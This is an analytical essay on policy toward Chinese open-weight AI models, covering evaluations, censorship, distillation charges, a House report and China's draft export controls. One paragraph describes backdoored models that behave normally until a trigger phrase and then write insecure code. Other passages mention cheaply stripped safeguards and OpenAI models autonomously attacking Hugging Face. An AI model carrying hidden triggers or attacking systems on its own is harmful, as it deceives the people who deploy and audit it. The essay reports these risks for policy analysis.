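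Some of the findings are out of date. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By July 2026 UK AISI had found the reverse on hacking tasks that both models always solved, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 costing $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. In a later CAISI evaluation, V4-Pro almost matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a public set of hard science questions (90% against 91%) but was further behind on a private programming test (44% against 60%). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called that model's safeguards and security "mixed", a milder judgement than DeepSeek had received.

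Chinese models are censored partly because the law requires them, their outputs and their training data to reflect "Core Socialist Values", according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. In research the article describes, Chinese coding models refused requests most strongly when they touched on Taiwanese independence or the Hong Kong democracy movement. Anyone with the weights can try to train this behaviour out, which would be impossible with a closed Chinese model.

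Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. A developer could train a model to act normally until it meets a particular phrase and then do something harmful, such as write insecure code. Testers might never try that phrase, and they cannot find the instruction by reading the model's billions of numbers. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick that backdoors of this kind "may be embedded" in Chinese models and that auditing gives only limited assurance, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. A closed model could hide a backdoor just as well. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, also treats the difficulty of auditing AI software as a problem with the technology, whoever makes it. Still, a government has more reason to worry about a supplier answerable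 to a rival state.

### Training on the outputs of American models

Critics also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, training one model on another's answers. Developers commonly do this with their own models, but American companies' terms of use forbid competitors from distilling theirs. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and two others. The American agencies allege that these companies made millions of requests to American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They say Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

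The section on DeepSeek lists twelve American models whose outputs DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 is too late even for the period they give. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available early enough. The charge may well be true, but the list is unreliable evidence for it.

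If the allegation is true, American companies unwillingly paid part of the cost of models that China presents as a public good. The agencies argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading for this reason. This is a serious complaint about fairness and property, but it does not make a model more dangerous to the people who download it.

A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models did not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of an earlier GLM model.

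### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that combines nearly all these concerns. The committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model matches their price and performance.

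The chairmen compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose equipment small American telephone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to trace, because users can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. They also warn that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards.

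Details from the companies make the comparison with Huawei less convincing. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees accept that this arrangement substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, which is inconvenient but a much smaller task than a national programme to dismantle telephone masts.

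The report makes 12 recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing those models systematically, requiring a record of the AI components in a product, and setting up an American open-weight initiative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The last of these shows that the chairmen care most about dependence on China and exposure to its censorship, both of which would fall if American weights replaced Chinese ones. The switch would not make release any less irreversible. An American model as capable as GLM-5.3 could not be recalled either, and criminals could strip its safeguards just as cheaply.

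### Disagreement in the West

The chairmen's support for American open models follows existing policy. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish open models and treated their adoption abroad as a strategic advantage. In September 2026 Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

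American companies disagree about open-weight models, largely in line with what they sell. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter in 2026 urging policymakers not to restrict them. Xinhua reported approvingly on the letter's argument that such models strengthen competition and spread the technology's benefits. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, Microsoft rents out computers, and Meta has published many models of its own. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open models with hacking skills close to the best available. OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models.

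The European Union wrote a compromise into its AI Act, which exempts providers of open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and from appointing a representative in the EU. Stan points out that these exemptions end once a model poses "systemic risk", and that regulators have been able to impose fines since August 2026.

European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights active for each token (a fragment of text), multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025, uses 37 billion weights at a time, and DeepSeek trained its underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a third of the threshold. Gomes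 adds that removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that whoever does it will rarely fall under the rules for modified models.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, which forced the company to withdraw them until 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. China's supporters see this as proof that countries relying on closed American models can suddenly lose them for reasons they have no say in. Even a restriction of less than three weeks is long enough to interrupt a public service. People worried about misuse can draw the opposite lesson, since a government can withdraw a dangerous model only if its weights are still private.

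### China's reply

Xi gave the most authoritative version of China's reply in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai. He called on countries to resist "overstretching the national security concept" on AI, and objected to any country putting its own security above everyone else's. He named no country and did not mention open weights, but the objection fits American controls on chips and proposed bans on Chinese models.

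In the same paragraph, however, Xi asked for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, therefore argues that Xi did not endorse open weights regardless of the risk. Chinese regulations require equal emphasis on development and security, and Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

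Xi's objection answers only part of the case against Chinese models. It has some force against the idea that a model is a threat because of where it comes from, particularly after Washington interrupted access to American models. It is much weaker against CAISI's hijacking results, which anyone can check by testing the same weights. China also applies a broad idea of security at home. Its internet regulator must approve every generative AI service offered in the country, and Help Net Security reports that no leading American model has that approval.

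In its August 2026 commentary, Xinhua blames American criticism on "strategic anxiety" and zero-sum thinking. It cites foreign partnerships as proof that Chinese models are "effective, safe and affordable", and says the industry letter defends the models that politicians accuse. But Xinhua describes the letter as being about open-weight models in general. Partnerships and downloads are reasonable evidence that a model is useful and cheap, but they are little evidence of whether it is safe.

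None of this addresses the danger of releasing a highly capable model that nobody can withdraw. Z.ai has come closer to an answer. When it launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few closed-model companies, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. It also held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Z.ai thus accepted that the model was risky but argued that defenders would gain more from it than attackers.

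There is some evidence that open-weight models help defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used them to fight off a break-in attempt in July 2026. The attackers were OpenAI models acting autonomously. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. But two weeks is very little time to repair software. Anthropic's partners had several months with Mythos Preview, and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time.

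### Whether restrictions could make AI less safe

Gomes offers a broader reply that does not depend on trusting China. If governments restrict open weights without providing an alternative, he argues, people who want the models will still get them through informal channels, foreign cloud services or suppliers not bound by Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI. His closest parallel is the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, after which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of them in about seven months.

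Gomes also points out that researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards using the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers. Keeping weights private therefore does not solve the problem by itself. But the developer can monitor, repair or shut down that service, which nobody can do for a published file.

The parallel with chips is also imperfect, because controls can reduce the supply of chips even when some are smuggled. Gomes's case is much stronger for weights that are already public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Slashdot, considers it ultimately impossible to ban China's open models, although Washington could keep them out of government contracts. Restriction can still work for a model that nobody has published yet, provided that every company able to build one withholds the weights.

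A limit that applied only in the West would not achieve this, because American companies would stop publishing and developers in Lagos and San Francisco would download Chinese models instead. Beijing's decision on whether to allow irreversible releases now matters most, since the open models most capable of hacking come from China.

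## China's own limits on releasing models

Webster thinks Beijing has yet to work out how the principle of equal emphasis on development and security applies to open weights. The principle also appears in the preamble of the 2023 Initiative. It does not establish which aim takes priority when the two conflict, as they do when a company wants to publish a model that can break into computer networks. Officials could therefore restrict releases once they judged the danger greater than the benefit, without giving up any stated principle.

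Much of the benefit China gets from open-weight models is domestic. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a response to its shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders think this shortage has left the country about two years behind the United States. Chinese chip makers can also design their products around open models.

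### From a scholars' proposal to talks with companies

In May 2026 a roundtable of Chinese legal scholars unofficially proposed sorting open-source AI into tiers. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options that summer ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. By August, Cheung and Wang thought Beijing was converging on a three-level scheme in which companies could release basic models freely, the strongest models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in the country.

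Officials had meanwhile begun talking to companies about export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to a 7 July Reuters report cited in RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). They also raised the idea of making it a national security offence to steal or leak Chinese model technology.

Ten days later Xi urged countries to encourage open source. On 21 July the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was still consulting Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Z.ai (Trivium China, 2026, *China is still mulling model controls*). One idea was to limit foreign users' downloads of model weights but still let them use the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Developing countries could then have rented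 Chinese models but not kept copies, which would have removed the main advantage Xinhua claimed for open models in August, when it compared them to owning a house.

### The October announcement

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026). It contains a proposal and an order, but many accounts of China's "AI ban" treat the two as one.

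The proposal is a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Companies may not export anything on the prohibited list and need a licence for anything on the restricted list. The draft adds 40 technologies; 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. The additions have no legal force until the ministries publish a final catalogue.

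The order took effect at once. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register with the commerce ministry, giving the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement sets out no procedure for refusing a registration.

Exporters must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. The last condition closely fits Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it would stay independent. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong,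 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, describes the case as an important push towards the new controls. Much of the announcement of those controls is about preventing sales like this one and has little to do with free downloads.

The listed situations do not explicitly include publishing weights. An open licence permits use abroad, so a release probably counts as licensing. But the registration form suits a sale to a known customer better than a file that anyone can download.

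The ministry presented the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, noting that it had changed the catalogue several times since 2001. It also gave a security reason that Western critics of open weights would recognise. According to Xinhua, its spokesperson warned that people outside any government's control could use AI-driven malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems.

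### Which models the draft would restrict

For large models, the draft uses three technical tests, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion weights.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A model of any size can also fall under the rules because of its training data. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天, 2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explains in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Chinese law uses these terms for information that bears on national security.

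China's threshold for training compute, 10²⁶ operations, is ten times the European one. By the same formula (six times the active weights times the training tokens), DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or one-thirtieth of the Chinese threshold. DeepSeek would have had to train a model of the same size on about 450 trillion tokens, instead of 14.8 trillion, to reach the threshold.

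Newer models are more likely to exceed the size limit. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 40% more than the limit, so the draft would cover it regardless of how much compute its training used. A model of this size could still fall below the compute threshold, because the formula counts only the weights that are active at one time. A model using 100 billion weights at a time would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶, more than eleven times as many as V3 used.

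Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is also over the size limit of 2 trillion weights. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives it 3.5 trillion, while the memory estimates earlier used 2.4 trillion, but both figures exceed the limit. Rong also lists Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, is under the size limit but ranks in the world's top ten, so it would meet the third test.

That ranking test is the hardest to apply. Neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian names the ranking that officials would use, and different rankings disagree. A model can also enter or leave the top ten because of a competitor's release. The other two limits are fixed numbers, so they cover more models as the technology advances. Even if the ministry raised them, the ranking test would still cover China's best models, because there is always a top ten. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from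 the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

These tests have little immediate effect on what most developing countries can run themselves, because few of their institutions have the hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3. A small Qwen model meets none of the three technical tests, and the draft would affect it only if Alibaba had trained it on protected data. The controls matter more to universities, cloud companies and governments that can afford large machines, and to everyone who rents a model from them.

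### How the draft treats open release

Companies may keep distributing weights they have already published, because the announcement excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong therefore expects no real restriction on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

Future releases, by contrast, would receive automatic licences, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry says the rules would "basically" achieve *ji bao ji chu* (即报即出), roughly "export as soon as you report it". Some readers call this near-automatic approval.

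The ministry's published answers also explain how the rules would apply to other ways of taking a restricted model abroad:

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it through an API, app, website or online software | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No export licence |
| Publishes its weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
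| Installs it abroad on the company's own cloud | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's machines | Licence application |

In most of the table, a Chinese company needs less permission the more control it keeps over its model. It needs no licence to offer a chatbot to users in Lagos, because the model stays on the company's computers, but it needs to file a full application to install a copy in a foreign ministry's data centre. Publishing weights gives up more control than any other arrangement, to people the developer cannot identify, yet it requires only one of the easiest licences. The Chinese ministry says it made this exception to support an open-source ecosystem.

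Although the licence is automatic, companies will have to report China's best models before publishing them once the catalogue takes effect. The ministry does not say in its answers whether officials could delay or refuse a licence. Officials could also change the terms later, when the reporting system would already be in place.

The exception doesn't cover everything. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies could not export technologies on the prohibited list at all. That would rule out publishing a model trained on core data, even for free.

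The draft is less clear about models that are good at hacking. It prohibits exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but only restricts exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. A general-purpose model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can find flaws and build attacks as well as write ordinary programs. If officials classed such a model as prohibited, its developer could not publish it. If they classed it as restricted, the developer could probably publish it as soon as it had filed the report, and the controls would do almost nothing to prevent the irreversible releases that worry Western researchers.

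Yuyuan Tantian offers a safety argument for releasing such models. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangerous behaviour takes far fewer, so open weights allow many more institutions to check a model and build safety tools. This is a good reason to give researchers the weights, but it leaves open how anyone would recall a model if they found something dangerous in it.

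### The first registrations

A week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese AI company, had registered, then released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. This is the best evidence so far that large open releases can continue under the new system. Yuyuan Tantian did not name the models or say how long registration took. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) notes that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions and that The Next Web had not verified the claim.

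English-language reports made the event sound more like a government decision than the Chinese post did. In the translation that Stan quotes, the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", and the headline describes them as cleared. The Chinese post says only that they completed registration, open-source release and licensing for overseas use. The difference matters because the rules then in force required registration, not approval. Registration did not stop the releases in these two cases, but the cases do not show how the licensing system would affect releases, because it did not yet exist.

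### Commercial reasons to keep models closed

Companies may stop publishing their best models even if Beijing lets them continue. Baidu keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed, and in 2025 Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a service. But by October 2026 Rong was referring to an open version of Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba has not moved steadily toward closed models.

Investors add to the pressure. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from backers including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and Rong expects Moonshot to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Several Chinese labs explain free releases as a way to win customers abroad, and shareholders may accept that reasoning. They will be less patient if other hosts use the same weights to undercut the company's own service.

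The draft also slightly favours closed models, because a company needs an export licence to publish a restricted model but not to sell access to it. While licences are automatic, the extra paperwork is probably too minor to determine which option a company chooses. However, a company that already wanted to close its best model would find it simpler to do so under these rules.

If Chinese companies stop releasing the weights of their flagship models, it will be hard to tell whether they did so for business reasons or because officials asked them to. In July, lab heads denied any such pressure. In either case, developing countries would lose access to the newest weights.

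### Whether the controls contradict the framing

The ranking test is the first reason to think these limits conflict with China's stated position. A model can reach the top ten by being good at mathematics or translation, neither of which makes it dangerous. Restricting a model because of its rank protects a competitive lead, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 Initiative's opposition to "technological monopolies" or with Xi's complaint about stretching national security too far. Chinese commentators are fairly open about this motive. Rong calls the listed technologies "national core assets" and sees the list partly as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI. Analysts quoted in Global Times said the revision was needed to stop core technologies leaving the country.

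The conflict is sharper for infrastructure than for weights. In article 4 of the 2025 Action Plan, China promised to help the Global South with computing power and data centres. Under the draft, as Rong describes it, a Chinese company would need a licence to export a complete computing centre with 10,000 or more accelerators, or to hand over the source code of the software that manages one. A company that builds and runs the centre itself could use an automatic licence. A government in Southeast Asia could therefore host a Chinese-run data centre more easily than it could acquire the knowledge to run its own, although China describes its aim as building capacity.

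China's defenders can reply that Beijing never promised to share everything. Article 5 of the Action Plan called for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology but did not define the term. The October draft defines it, and the definition is generous to open models. In July, officials were considering limits on foreign downloads; three months later, the same officials proposed automatic licences. Lawyers involved in the drafting told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had revised the AI entries over several months and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The lawyers did not say whether those suggestions covered open release, but the timing is consistent with successful lobbying.

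The ministry's spokesperson also tied the draft to shared development, repeating China's support for AI capacity building in the Global South and promising easier exports for cooperation among WAICO members. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's rules, which it calls non-discriminatory, with a January 2025 American framework that treated countries differently and with proposals for an alliance of democracies to control AI. The preference for WAICO members weakens this contrast because it also depends on which group a country has joined. But the preference is mild, since countries outside WAICO can still download whatever Chinese companies publish.

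For open weights, the second reading fits the October text better. Beijing could have stopped foreigners from downloading China's best models, but it proposed to license new releases automatically. The first reading is stronger for chips, computing clusters and technical knowledge, where the draft keeps China in control. But the Action Plan's wording would also permit much tighter limits. If the ministry later ended automatic licences for the top ten models, developing countries would have to rent those models or wait for older ones.
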